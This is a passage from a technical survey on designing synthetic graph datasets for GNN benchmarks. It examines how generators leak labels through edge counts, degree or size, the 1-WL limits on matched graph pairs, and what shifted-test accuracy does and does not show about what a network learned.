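No pooling method was best in every test. After training on random negatives, a few still did well on near misses for particular properties. For example, SoPool-BiMap, a second-order method, scored 0.85 on antisymmetry, and soft attention scored 0.81 on irreflexivity.

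The fall to 0.5 on function-related properties is what we would expect from a network that relies on edge density. Functions have one edge per node at every size, while evenly drawn random graphs have n/2, so the rule "fewer than two edges per node" still separates them as the graphs grow. Near misses also have about one edge per node, so the rule accepts all of them along with the functions and scores exactly 50%. Che and colleagues didn't test for this rule, and other rules could produce the same score.

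### How an edit can give away the label

Training on near misses rules out the density rule but can introduce a new leak. This follows from the definitions and the editing procedure, and is not a finding of the paper.

A function on 8 nodes has exactly 8 edges. Flipping any one of the 64 table entries breaks the property, because it either adds an edge, giving some node two outgoing edges, or removes one, leaving some node with none. The algorithm therefore practically never makes a second flip. The negatives have 9 edges (in 56 of the 64 cases) or 7 (in the other 8), so edge count separates the classes perfectly.

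This rule also works on larger graphs, since a function on n nodes always has n edges. If m is the number of edges, a network can compute

ReLU(m − n) + ReLU(n − m),

which is 0 for every function and 1 for every negative made by one flip. A high score on these near misses therefore doesn't show that the network has learned to check each node. On graphs in general, the rule would be nearly useless as a test for functions. About 4.4 billion graphs on 8 nodes have exactly 8 edges, and only 8⁸ of them, or roughly one in 264, are functions.

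A better edit is to move the starting point of an edge, replacing u→v with w→v, where w is a node that doesn't already have an edge to v:

| Graph on 8 nodes | Edges | Outgoing edges | Function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | One at every node | Yes |
| One edge added | 9 | Two at one node | No |
| One edge removed | 7 | None at one node | No |
| Starting point moved from u to w | 8 | None at u, two at w | No |

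The move keeps the number of incoming edges at every node, and therefore the total edge count. It changes the outgoing edges, which the property concerns. A network that also passes messages against the direction of the edges can count them. The move requires two flips, which the algorithm tries only after single flips have failed.

Equivalence has a different leak. An equivalence relation divides the nodes into groups, with edges in both directions between all members of a group and a loop at every node. Flipping one entry between two different nodes breaks symmetry, because it leaves an edge with no partner in the opposite direction. Flipping the entry for a loop breaks reflexivity. No single-flip negative therefore violates transitivity alone, and a network can score 1.0 on these negatives without any information about transitivity, arguably the hardest of the three conditions. To test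 transitivity, the generator would have to flip the entries for both directions between two nodes, for example by removing both edges between two members of a group of at least three.

### Scores of 0.5 on connex and total order

The change in size between training and test may explain the scores on connex and total order better than an inability to detect a change of one edge. A single flip always changes the edge count, so even 1-WL can distinguish a positive from its own near miss.

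In a total order, the nodes are ranked, and each has an edge to itself and to every node above it. With n nodes, that makes n(n + 1)/2 edges, or 91 for the base size of 13. Near misses have 90 or 92, so edge count again separates the training classes perfectly. But the training data don't show how this number changes with size. A network that has learned "91 edges" or "7 edges per node" will reject both the total orders on 14 nodes, which have 105 edges, and their near misses, so its accuracy will be 50%.

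The training set is also much less varied than its size suggests. All total orders on 13 nodes are the same graph with the nodes renumbered. Usman and colleagues used Alloy to list them, and the list has 15,511 entries because Alloy removes many renumbered copies but not all. A GNN gives the same answer for all of these, so in effect it trains on a single positive graph. Their list of equivalence relations on 20 nodes has 10,946 entries, of which only 627 differ by more than numbering.

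For connex, edge count isn't enough, but the extra features of ID-GNN-Fast can supply the rest. Let L be the number of loops and D the number of node pairs with edges in both directions. The walks of length 1 that return to their starting node add up to L, and those of length 2 add up to L + 2D. A network with these counts can therefore work out

number of connected pairs = m − L − D.

A graph with n nodes is connex exactly when all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of nodes are connected. On 6 nodes, connex graphs have 15 connected pairs and near misses have 14. On 7 nodes, they have 21 and 20, so a cutoff between 14 and 15 accepts both classes and gives 50% accuracy.

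Che and colleagues report that sensitivity scores typically started high on small graphs and fell sharply as the graphs grew, which is consistent with this explanation. Measuring accuracy on new near misses at the base size would help distinguish a failure to detect the edit from a failure to extend the rule to larger graphs.

### Matching average degree

A generator can also match the classes statistically, without pairing individual graphs. In *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Pooling-Induced Substructures*, Sbicego, Dong and Thanou (2026) used stochastic block models to build two datasets of 10,000 graphs this way. In both datasets, the label depends on how groups of nodes fit together, and the two classes have the same expected average degree.

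Graphs in Macro-Hierarchies have around 200 nodes in 6 to 8 large communities, each made up of smaller ones. In one class, the large communities form a ring; in the other, they form two sides with links mainly between the sides. Two large communities that are adjacent in the pattern get edges with probability 0.01 + δ, where δ is between 0.002 and 0.014. The generator then sets the edge probability for the remaining pairs so that the expected degree is equal across classes. A smaller δ makes the pattern harder to detect.

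Each Granular-Hierarchies graph has 200 nodes in 6 to 8 clusters. In one class the clusters are equal in size, while in the other, two are four times the size of the rest. The generator adjusts the edge probability within clusters to equalise the expected degree. This seems to have worked for the edge count, which averages 600 with a standard deviation of 23. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about √600 ≈ 24, so any difference between the classes is probably small.

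Two classes can have the same average degree but different spreads of degree. Suppose a graph has six clusters, an average expected degree of 5, an edge probability of 0.01 between clusters, and a single edge probability within clusters. If the clusters are equal in size, every node has an expected degree of 5. If they are unequal, the expected degree is about 6 in the large clusters and 3 in the small ones, because nodes in large clusters have more potential neighbours. A GNN can easily detect degrees. The generator could avoid this difference by using a separate within-cluster probability for each cluster, but the description mentions only one.

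At medium difficulty, GIN made little use of any such difference. Its accuracy was 53.7% on Granular-Hierarchies and 52.5% on Macro-Hierarchies, against 95.7% and 99.1% for the new method, PSA-GNN. Sbicego and colleagues say that message-passing networks are expressive enough to solve these tasks in principle if they are sufficiently deep. GIN's failure must then be one of learning. PSA-GNN also had a considerable advantage, because the Leiden algorithm had divided each graph into communities before training.

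A further experiment supports the idea that GIN's difficulty was finding the communities. When Sbicego and colleagues gave the nodes features that strongly indicated their community, GIN's accuracy on Granular-Hierarchies rose to 92.7%. Its accuracy on Macro-Hierarchies remained at chance, since identifying the small communities isn't enough to determine how the large ones connect.

### The 1-WL limit on matching

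Perfect matching makes the task impossible for a standard GNN. Suppose each positive graph has a negative partner, and the 1-WL test ends with the same number of nodes of each colour in both. The network then gives both graphs the same output, so it classifies exactly one of them correctly. Its accuracy on any set of complete pairs is therefore 50%, regardless of its weights or how much data it was trained on.

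If a share q of the pairs differ in their 1-WL colours, the network can at best classify both graphs correctly in those pairs and one graph in each of the others. Its accuracy a therefore satisfies

a ≤ q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2, which means q ≥ 2a − 1.

An accuracy of 80% on paired graphs implies that at least 60% of the pairs differ in something 1-WL can detect. That difference may be the intended property or something that accompanies it.

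Pairs that match completely rarely arise by accident, and Zopf found none in 8 of 11 common datasets. Regular graphs are an easy source of such pairs because, according to *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021), 1-WL can't distinguish any two regular graphs with the same size and degree. Dasoulas and colleagues tested GIN on an existing dataset of this kind. Each graph is a ring of 41 nodes in which every node also has edges to the nodes k steps away, and the label is k, which takes ten values. GIN's accuracy was exactly at chance, 10.0% with a standard deviation of zero, while CLIP with 16 colourings reached 90.8%.

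*The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization* (Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues, 2020) introduces EXP, a dataset of 600 matched pairs for a harder property. Each graph represents a logical formula, and its label is whether any assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. The two graphs in a pair have opposite labels but the same 1-WL colours, so a GCN is certain to score 50%. With random node features, the GCN reached 96.6% to 98.0%. A network that passes messages between triples of nodes reached 99.7%. PPGN scored 50.0% even though it has enough expressive power in theory, so a chance score on matched pairs doesn't show that an architecture is incapable of the task.

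Abboud and colleagues also built a version called CEXP, in which a few added edges make half of the pairs distinguishable by 1-WL. By the formula above, a standard GCN can reach at most 75% accuracy on CEXP. In practice, it had trouble even with the distinguishable pairs, which Abboud and colleagues attribute to its being trained to fit the indistinguishable ones at the same time. A network with random values in half of its feature dimensions learned both kinds of pair perfectly.

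### Why connectivity always needs a proxy

The hexagon and the two triangles show that connectivity is not something 1-WL colours determine. They are also the smallest case of a general recipe for matched pairs:

1. Take any connected graph that has a cycle, and make two separate copies of it. This is the disconnected graph.
2. Choose an edge u–v on the cycle. In the two copies, it appears as u₁–v₁ and u₂–v₂.
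3. Replace these two edges with u₁–v₂ and u₂–v₁. The result is connected, because each copy still holds together without the edge and the new edges join the copies.

Both copies of a node have the same kinds of neighbours before and after the exchange, so their 1-WL colours do not change. The two graphs have the same number of nodes and edges, and each node has the same degree in both. Applying this construction to a triangle gives the hexagon.

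Therefore, no standard GNN can compute connectivity correctly on all graphs. If one beats chance on a connectivity dataset, it must be using a proxy, meaning another feature that correlates with connectivity in that dataset. In the CLIP data, the proxy could be the extra edge. In other datasets, it might be a node without neighbours or a component with an unusual pattern of degrees. A proxy can even be exact on a narrow range of graphs. For example, if no graph has a cycle, a graph on n nodes is connected exactly when it has n − 1 edges. The recipe needs a cycle, so it can't produce a counterexample among these graphs.

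A stronger network can tell more graphs apart, so the matching has to be adjusted to the network. ID-GNN-Fast can separate the hexagon from the triangles by its walk counts, but if it counts walks only up to length 4, it can't separate a ring of ten nodes from two rings of five. Random features have no such fixed limit, although they can still be impractical. *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (2026) constructs pairs of connected graphs with no more than eight neighbours per node. With a fixed number of colours, the number of random colourings needed to tell these pairs apart grows exponentially with the size of the graphs.

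Even a network that can compute connectivity may learn a proxy instead. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can compute connectivity exactly in graphs of diameter up to 3^L, or 9 for two layers. A graph's diameter is the length of the shortest path between its two most distant nodes.

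Training graphs within the limit pushed the model towards the exact algorithm, while those beyond it pushed the model towards a simple rule based on node degrees. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs within the limit, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the exact algorithm.

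## Tuning difficulty

Researchers often call one generated dataset harder than another, but a generator has at least four separate dials for difficulty:

- How strongly the confound predicts the label. In Spurious-Motif, the bias strength b sets this.
- How easy the confound is to read. ER-color makes its confound very easy to read by encoding purple and cyan with the value 100 instead of 1.
- How hard the intended property is to compute. Zhou, Kharlamov and Kostylev (2025), in *GLoRa*, vary the length of the path that decides the answer.
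- How far the test graphs differ from the training graphs. Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025), in *GraphUniverse*, train networks on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and test them on graphs with 200 or 500 more.

Making a confound stronger or easier to detect does not affect a network that does not use it. But longer paths and larger test graphs can lower accuracy even without a confound, as larger graphs did in GOOD-Motif.

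*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), which is not about graphs, controls a shortcut's predictivity and availability separately. Its generator adds together two features, one intended and one a shortcut. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign matches the label. For ρ = 0.9, the generator draws the feature from a normal distribution centred on +1.28 for one class and −1.28 for the other. A feature's availability is how easily a network picks it up, which depends partly on an amplification factor. Multiplying a feature by 10 makes it more available but leaves its sign, and therefore ρ, unchanged.

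A shortcut's correlation with the label and its availability are harder to separate once a network starts learning. In experiments on non-graph data, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that strengthening the correlation also raised the shortcut's measured availability. Raising b in Spurious-Motif may therefore make the base easier to learn, even though the bases look the same.

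### Doubling the number of nodes

Graph statistics are also tied to one another. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with n nodes, any three nodes form a triangle with probability p³, so the expected number of triangles is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 · p³.

Suppose a researcher trains a network on graphs with 20 nodes and p = 0.2, and wants test graphs that are twice as large. There are two obvious ways to choose p for the larger graphs:

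| | 20 nodes, p = 0.2 | 40 nodes, same p | 40 nodes, same mean degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density (share of node pairs with an edge) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.097 |
| Mean degree | 3.8 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Expected triangles | 9.1 | 79.0 | 9.1 |
| Standard deviation of the triangle count | 4.9 | 19.0 | 4.2 |
| Triangles per node | 0.46 | 1.98 | 0.23 |

When random graphs grow from 20 to 40 nodes, keeping the edge probability p at 0.2 roughly doubles the mean degree and gives almost nine times as many triangles. Keeping the mean degree at 3.8 instead leaves the number of triangles about the same, because a graph with mean degree c has close to c³/6 triangles on average at any size. But this halves both the density and the number of triangles per node, and a network with mean pooling would detect the latter.

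The choice also affects how hard the intended property is to detect. If the positive graphs contain one extra triangle, the triangle count rises by a fifth of a standard deviation in the small graphs but only a twentieth in the larger graphs with the same p. A researcher who meant to change only the size of the test graphs therefore also makes the signal much harder to find.

### GLoRa

GLoRa tests whether a network can follow a long path. It uses directed graphs in which each node has two numbers as features. A source node has 1 as its first number, an ordinary node has 1 as its second, and a "hole" has 0 as its second. Each node's other number is random and never close to 0 or 1. The label of the target node is true if a path of at most d edges runs from the source to the target without passing through a hole.

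In the simplest version of this dataset, every graph would be a single chain, with a hole somewhere in the middle if the label is false. A network could then solve the task by checking whether the graph contains a hole anywhere, without following the path. GLoRa's generator is designed to prevent this:

1. Build a main chain from the source to the target, with a random length between two thirds of d and d. If the label is false, turn one node between the two ends into a hole.
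2. Add 5 to 10 alternative chains that leave an existing chain and rejoin one further on, each with a hole. Routes through them are about as long as the main chain.
3. Turn two or three more random nodes into holes. If the label is true, add one extra hole and leave the main chain alone.

Because the length varies, a network cannot use the exact length as a cue. The alternative chains put holes in both classes, and the third step is supposed to give both classes the same distribution of hole counts.

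That match is only approximate in the printed algorithm, because the third step can pick a node that is already a hole. This happens more often in the positive graphs, where all the extra holes go to the alternative chains. By a rough calculation, positive graphs average 9.0 holes and negative graphs 9.7 for d = 5. For d = 15, the averages are 10.2 and 10.5. This difference could raise a score somewhat above 50%, but it can't explain near-perfect accuracy.

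Zhou and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, any function that fits all of them must depend on a path of length d, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof requires the dataset to contain pairs of graphs that are nearly identical except at chosen nodes. Two of the random numbers are within 0.5 of each other about one time in 20, and an average graph for d = 5 has 19 of them, so the probability that two graphs match closely is around 1 in 10²⁴. The experiments used 8,000 training graphs for each d, far too few for the theorem to apply. High accuracy on new graphs is still good evidence that a network follows the path, but that evidence depends on there being no obvious easier rule that would work as well.

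Older benchmarks often allowed a shortcut. In Synthetic Chains, the first node of a chain holds the class of all the others, so a network that pools information from the whole graph can find it without following the chain. Ring Transfer has only five different examples, which a network can memorise. Colour-Connectivity does require long paths, but Zhou and colleagues know of no GNN that can express a function that solves it. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adds that simple changes to the edges turn many synthetic long-range tasks into short-range ones. A direct edge from source to target wouldn't solve GLoRa, because the label also depends on the nodes in between.

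Zhou and colleagues tested more than 35 systems with d from 3 to 15 and gave the GNNs d + 2 layers, which is always enough to reach the source. Most systems' accuracy dropped before d reached 9. The best systems were variants of GatedGCN, which learn how much information to let through each edge, but even they did poorly beyond d = 11. Graph transformers did badly even on very short paths.

Shortcut learning does not explain this failure, because the training and test graphs come from the same generator and even the leading systems were close to 50% on ordinary test graphs at d = 13. Zhou and colleagues also checked for three common problems in deep GNNs and found evidence against each. The states of the target nodes had not converged to a single value, only a limited number of paths led to each target, and the training signal still reached the first layer. The cause remains unknown.

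Increasing d lengthens the path, but it also enlarges the graph and deepens the network. The average graph has 19 nodes for d = 5, 33 for d = 10 and 50 for d = 15. Adding nodes to the alternative chains while keeping d and the number of layers fixed would test how much of the decline comes from graph size.

Mathys, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *LRIM*, object that tasks like GLoRa give all-or-nothing feedback: a network solves them or learns almost nothing. Their own benchmark puts a value sᵢ of +1 or −1 on each node of a grid and asks for

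sᵢ · Σ sⱼ / r^(2+σ),

where the sum runs over all other nodes j and r is the distance between i and j. A smaller σ gives distant nodes more weight. With the easy setting, σ = 1.5, a node ten steps away counts about 1/3,200 as much as a neighbour, and with the hard setting, σ = 0.6, about 1/400. Partial progress is visible because including more distant nodes steadily reduces the error. But this dial has a side effect too: Mathys and colleagues adjust the simulated temperature for each σ and grid size, so the patterns of +1 and −1 change along with the distances that matter.

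### When long paths teach a shortcut

Failures on GLoRa are easy to see because accuracy drops on the ordinary test set. But if an easier rule is available, longer paths can lead a network to learn that rule instead and still score nearly perfectly.

In their study of transformers and graph connectivity, Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on Erdős–Rényi graphs with 20 nodes and p = 0.08 to predict, for every pair of nodes, whether a path joins them. The networks got every pair right in almost all new graphs of the same kind, but in almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques. More layers and an extensive search over training settings didn't help.

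The chains were not too long for the network. As the earlier section on matched classes explained, a simplified transformer with two layers can handle paths of up to nine edges, and a chain of ten nodes has exactly nine. To find out why the network had not learned to follow them, Ye and colleagues proved that under certain symmetry assumptions each layer's weights split into two parts:

- An algorithmic part passes information only along edges. Over several layers it computes powers of the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of neighbours. The entries of the k-th power count the walks of length k between two nodes.
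- A heuristic part adds up information from all nodes, whether or not they have an edge. It produces scores such as the product of two nodes' degrees.

In sparse random graphs, two nodes with many neighbours are usually both in the largest component, so a high product of their degrees is a good sign that a path joins them. In a graph made of two disconnected ten-node cliques, every node has degree 9, so the product is 81 for every pair, whether or not a path joins them.

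This split explains why training on graphs with paths beyond the network's limit favours the degree rule. If two connected nodes are too far apart for the algorithmic part, only the heuristic part can raise their score, so training strengthens it. Disconnected nodes weaken the heuristic part, because it wrongly gives them a high score too. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs beyond the limit, the same two-layer transformer succeeded on the two chains. Including a small share of such graphs did no harm.

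Making the training graphs too easy also caused problems. A one-layer network can handle paths of at most three edges, and training worked best when the longest paths had exactly three. When the longest had two, the network handled short chains but failed on longer ones, and when they had four, it had trouble learning the algorithm at all. So whether a network takes a shortcut can depend on how difficult the intended property is relative to what the network can compute.

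### Setting the correlation with a graph statistic

Ye and colleagues didn't choose how well degree would predict connectivity. That followed from the random-graph model. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Graph Classification Datasets in Benchmarks for Assessing GNNs*, provide a way to set the correlation between a graph statistic and the label directly. For a single statistic, up to scale, they first calculate

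Y = r · n₁ + √(1 − r²) · n₀.

Here n₁ is the statistic, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, n₀ is independent noise, and r is the desired correlation. They then divide the range of Y into classes and generate a graph with the chosen value of the statistic. The formula extends to several independent statistics if their squared correlations sum to at most 1. One of their examples uses three statistics, with correlations of −0.7, 0.1 and 0.7.

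The correlation r is not the share of graphs that the statistic classifies correctly. If n₁ and n₀ are normally distributed and the cut is in the middle, the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π:

| r | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy | 53% | 60% | 67% | 75% | 86% |

No network can do better than this on new graphs, since the rest of Y is noise. This makes r different from b in Spurious-Motif, where the motif always determines the label, whatever the value of b. With a single statistic, a low r makes the label unpredictable, and the network has no separate intended property to learn instead.

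Li and colleagues built two series of nine datasets from Erdős–Rényi graphs, with 4,096 graphs in each dataset. They varied how strongly the label correlated with a graph's average degree and average clustering coefficient. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of its pairs of neighbours that are connected to each other. In the Syn-Degree series, both statistics had correlations with the label from 0.1 to 0.9. In the Syn-CC series, only clustering correlated with the label, over the same range. They compared a GIN with a small network whose only input was the average degree.

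On Syn-Degree, both networks' accuracy rose roughly linearly with r, and the gap between them stayed small. On Syn-CC, the GIN's accuracy rose similarly, while the degree-only network did no better than guessing. Li and colleagues concluded that the GIN captures both degree and clustering.

The result for degree is convincing, but the one for clustering is doubtful. The clustering coefficient is 0 for a hexagon and 1 for two triangles, yet a GIN without informative features can't distinguish the two. The GIN may instead have used something that accompanied clustering, such as the number of nodes. An Erdős–Rényi graph has an expected clustering coefficient of p and a mean degree of p(n − 1), so clustering can vary at a constant mean degree only if n varies too. In the table of triangles above, the first and last columns have the same mean degree, but their clustering coefficients are 0.2 and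 0.097, and the graph with the lower coefficient has twice as many nodes. If Li and colleagues used unmodified Erdős–Rényi graphs for Syn-CC, size predicts the label, and a GIN can easily detect size. Giving the simple network the number of nodes as a second input would test this.

### Generators with many settings

Other generators, such as GraphWorld by Palowitch and colleagues, vary many settings at once to test which graph neural networks do well on which kinds of graphs. *Beyond Real-world Benchmark Datasets* (Maekawa, Noda and colleagues, 2022) varies class sizes, node features, graph size and homophily, which is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class.

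These generators vary difficulty without controlling confounds. In GraphWorld's node-level task, for example, both the edges and the node features indicate a node's class, and the researchers don't designate either as the intended property. Still, an MLP and a GNN called FiLM did not respond when edges became more concentrated within classes, which suggests that they relied on the features.

GraphWorld's counting task shows why the lack of control matters. Networks had to predict how many tailed triangles (triangles with an extra edge hanging from one corner) an Erdős–Rényi graph contains. Error is scaled so that always predicting the average scores 1 and perfect counting scores 0. With the settings that worked best across datasets, GIN's error was 0.21 and every other GNN's was close to 1. Linear regression on edge density alone did better than all the GNNs except GIN, with an error of 0.52.

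Palowitch and colleagues took this as a sign that GIN has some ability to count, but it may only have used density more effectively. The expected number of tailed triangles grows with the fourth power of p, so a curve fitted to density works much better than a linear regression. Comparing GIN with a regression that fits a curve, or using graphs with equal numbers of edges, would show whether GIN detects anything beyond density.

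In each of GraphWorld's node-level datasets, the training and test nodes belong to a single graph. Van Langendonck and colleagues designed GraphUniverse to test networks on new graphs. It first defines a set of communities, each with its own typical features, degrees and links to other communities. It then generates graphs that each include some of these communities, drawing each graph's size, homophily and average degree from chosen ranges. The training and test graphs therefore share community definitions. Testing on new graphs changes the rankings. For example, GIN did very well when trained and tested on one graph, but poorly on new graphs.

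Van Langendonck and colleagues also checked how the settings affect each other. They generated 100 families of 30 graphs with random settings and correlated each setting with the graphs' measured properties. Homophily and average degree came out close to their targets, but both also changed how well a node's neighbourhood predicts its community. This check is useful for any generator because it reveals side effects before anyone trains a network.

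In their tests with shifted graphs, raising homophily by 10 percentage points lowered some networks' accuracy if they had trained on graphs with low homophily, but raised it if they had trained on graphs with medium homophily. One likely reason is that low homophily is informative too. With five equal communities, a random edge joins two members of the same community 20% of the time. At a homophily of 5%, a neighbour is good evidence of which community a node does *not* belong to. At 15%, which is closer to the random rate, much of that evidence is gone. At 50%, an increase makes neighbours more informative.

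The effect of graph size depended on the task. Accuracy at identifying communities fell by only about 2% on much larger graphs. When counting triangles, GIN did well on graphs of the training size but failed on larger ones, while two networks with more complex architectures continued to do well.

### The 2026 challenge

The largest comparison so far uses GraphUniverse. *Topological Deep Learning Challenge 2026* (Bernárdez, Telyatnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 34 teams submitted 68 networks. Some were GNNs, and others were topological neural networks (TNNs), which also pass messages between larger units such as triangles and rings. The 12 configurations combined three levels of homophily, two average degrees and two shapes of degree distribution. Each network had to identify communities and count triangles, with three training runs per configuration and task.

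The table shows averages for the 34 GNNs and 31 TNNs in the main analysis. The triangle error is the mean squared error divided by the total number of triangles in the test graphs.

| | Low homophily | Medium | High | Low degree | High degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community accuracy, GNNs | 30.9% | 38.7% | 57.7% | 39.9% | 44.9% |
| Community accuracy, TNNs | 30.6% | 40.0% | 59.7% | 41.0% | 45.9% |
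| Triangle error, GNNs | 0.09 | 0.61 | 1.43 | 0.36 | 1.06 |
| Triangle error, TNNs | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

GNNs and TNNs were almost equal at identifying communities, but the GNNs' average error in counting triangles was 1.85 times that of the TNNs. Several GNNs that receive extra structural information, such as counts of small subgraphs, did much better than the TNN average. Bernárdez and colleagues therefore suggest paying more attention to what structural information a network receives than to whether it is a GNN or a TNN.

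Higher homophily and higher degree improved the community scores and worsened the triangle scores, so how hard a configuration is depends on the task. Part of this difference comes from the triangle error measure, which divides squared error by the total count. If all edges fall within k equal communities, each community is like a small random graph with the same mean degree c, and the whole graph has about k · c³/6 triangles instead of c³/6. If a network's counts are always off by 10%, having k times as many triangles makes its squared error k² times as large and the total count k times as large, so its score gets k times worse. The higher errors at high homophily are therefore not evidence that triangles became harder to count.

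The low-degree setting may also miss part of its target range of 1 to 2.5, because GraphUniverse adds edges to join any disconnected parts of a graph. A connected graph with n nodes has at least n − 1 edges and therefore a mean degree of at least 2 − 2/n. If the challenge kept this step, targets between 1 and about 2 were impossible to meet, and the actual graphs were denser and more alike than the range suggests.

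None of the 12 configurations includes a planted confound, and the scores come from test graphs with the same settings as the training graphs. A network that estimates the number of triangles from the number of edges can therefore do fairly well without detecting any triangles. GraphUniverse could test for shortcuts with its existing setting for how far apart the communities' typical degrees are. If this setting were high in training and low at test, degree would be a confound for community, and a network that relied on degree would lose accuracy on the test graphs.

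## What test scores show about what was learned

A researcher who runs this test on GraphUniverse can't tell from the scores alone what the network learned. Further assumptions are needed to conclude from a drop in accuracy that the network relied on degree, or from steady accuracy that it learned the intended property.

### When accuracy falls

"Accuracy fell on the shifted test, so the network used the shortcut" needs three premises:

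1. Only the confound changed between training and test, and what changed was its relation to the label, not its range of values.
2. The network can express the intended property.
3. A control network, trained without the confound, passes the same test.

If premise 1 is certain, a fall in the test score proves that the predictions depend on the confound. Shortcut learning usually means something stronger, that the network could have learned the property but relied on the confound instead. On the coloured hexagons, a standard GNN loses 40 points when the colours become random, but it had no other feature it could use. Premise 2 excludes such cases, and checking premise 3 can reveal changes that nobody noticed.

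Spurious-Motif violates premise 1, because its test graphs are also more than three times as large as its training graphs. Chen and colleagues, in the paper that introduced CIGA, ran ERM on their own version of the dataset, which combines the same two changes:

| Training data | ERM test accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Base unrelated to the label (b = 0.33) | 59.49 (3.50) |
| b = 0.60 | 55.48 (4.84) |
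| b = 0.90 | 49.64 (4.63) |
| All graphs shuffled, so that training and test graphs come from the same mixture | 88.70 (0.17) |

Accuracy at b = 0.90 is 39 points below the result for shuffled data, but the base accounts for only about 10 of those points. The proper control is the network trained at b = 0.33, which had no confound and was given the same kind of test, and its accuracy is already 29 points below the result for shuffled data.

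Training accuracy, which exceeded 99% for most methods, also suggests that the base was not the only cue. If those methods include ERM at b = 0.90, the network misclassified fewer than 90 of the 9,000 training graphs, so it correctly classified at least 810 of the roughly 900 that contradict the base. It either detected the motif in those graphs or memorised them.

*Improving Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (Purgał, 2020) tests whether a network can tell if a path joins two marked nodes. A basic three-layer graph attention network, trained on random 32-node graphs, scored 98.7% on new graphs of the same kind. It scored only 58.1% on graphs made of two separate chains, where the marked nodes were either at the two ends of one chain or on different chains.

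Three layers carry information across three edges, so no node can receive information from both marked nodes if they are more than six edges apart. The chains had lengths from 2 to 32. If length counts edges and each length appears once with each label, the network can classify both graphs correctly at the five shortest lengths and gets one of the two right at each longer length. That gives (10 + 26)/62 = 58.1%, which matches the reported score. The network must have used some proxy on the random graphs, but on the chains it did as well as three layers allow. A variant with an attention window that widens at each layer scored 86.3%.

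*Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale* includes the kind of control that premise 3 requires. On function-related properties, the scores of networks trained on random negatives fell to around 0.5 on near misses, but most networks trained on near misses did well on the same test. Graph sizes were the same in both cases, so the choice of training negatives caused the difference.

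For connex and total order, the control's score stays near 0.5, so a low score after training on random negatives isn't evidence of a shortcut. Because of the leak described earlier, a control may also pass by counting edges, so its success doesn't establish premise 2.

### When accuracy holds

Sustained accuracy on a test shows that the network learned the property only if the test breaks every confound that was available in training. A researcher can deliberately break only the known confounds. Testing on graphs from several generators helps, because a correlation that one random-graph model produces may be absent from another.

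Purgał did this in 2020, before Spurious-Motif existed. The task was to decide whether a graph contains a cycle. The million training graphs had 32 nodes and independent random edges, with the edge probability set so that about half the graphs had a cycle. The test graphs came from the same generator, from smaller and larger versions of it, and from two other sources. One produced random trees and added an edge to half of them. The other produced simple lines and cycles with 3 to 64 nodes. These are the accuracies in per cent:

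| Network | Random, 32 nodes | Random, 16 nodes | Random, 64 nodes | Trees, 32 nodes | Lines and cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFN | 99.6 | 87.4 | 91.0 | 81.4 | 8.9 |
| GCN | 100.0 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 87.6 | 24.2 |
| GraphStar | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 90.1 | 14.5 |
| expGNN | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 95.0 | 57.3 |

GFN receives node degrees as part of its input, GraphStar adds a few extra nodes that exchange information with all other nodes, and expGNN, Purgał's own design, uses random node identifiers and a widening attention window. GraphStar was wrong on about six in seven of the simplest possible cycles. Someone who had varied only the size of the random graphs would have missed this and concluded that it had learned to detect cycles.

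Half of these graphs are lines, so a network that always gave the same answer would score 50%. GFN scored 8.9%, so it must have distinguished lines from cycles but mostly swapped their labels. A long line differs from a long cycle only near its two ends, so GFN was probably reacting to the ends. If so, ends must have been associated with the presence of cycles in the random graphs, whereas here they indicate that there is no cycle.

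Purgał concluded that the networks had learned something other than the intended property, and added that standard GNNs can't really express cycle detection. The conclusion holds up, but whether GNNs can detect cycles depends on their depth. A message-passing network can do it by marking nodes as removed, with each layer removing every node that has at most one remaining neighbour. If any nodes remain at the end, the graph has a cycle. This takes 32 layers for a line of 64 nodes, so a shallow network can't do it in general. But limited depth doesn't explain a score of 8.9%, since a single layer is enough to detect that a line has ends.

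Another task in the same paper works as a control for graph size. Networks trained on graphs with 16 nodes had to detect a node with at least seven neighbours, which is easy for a GNN. GFN and GraphStar still scored 100% on graphs with 32 nodes. When the task was to detect four nodes that are all connected to each other, scores fell with the same increase in size, from 81.4% to 50.7% for GFN and from 97.7% to 53.3% for GraphStar. Larger graphs alone therefore don't make these two networks fail. The result is less clear for the GCN, which dropped to 83% even on the easy task.

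### Two networks that both score 80%

Even a well-designed shifted test can give two very different networks the same score. For example, suppose the three-class task with motifs and bases is tested on graphs with random bases. One network predicts the class from the base on 30% of the graphs and from the motif on the rest. Another predicts from the motif on 70% of the graphs and picks a class at random on the rest. A random base indicates the right class a third of the time, the same as a random pick, so both networks score 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 80%.

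The researcher can tell the two networks apart by splitting the test graphs according to whether the base and the motif indicate the same label. The graphs where they indicate different labels form a conflict test set.

| Test graphs | Follows the base on 30% | Guesses on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Random bases | 80% | 80% |
| Base and motif agree | 100% | 80% |
| Base and motif conflict | 70% | 80% |

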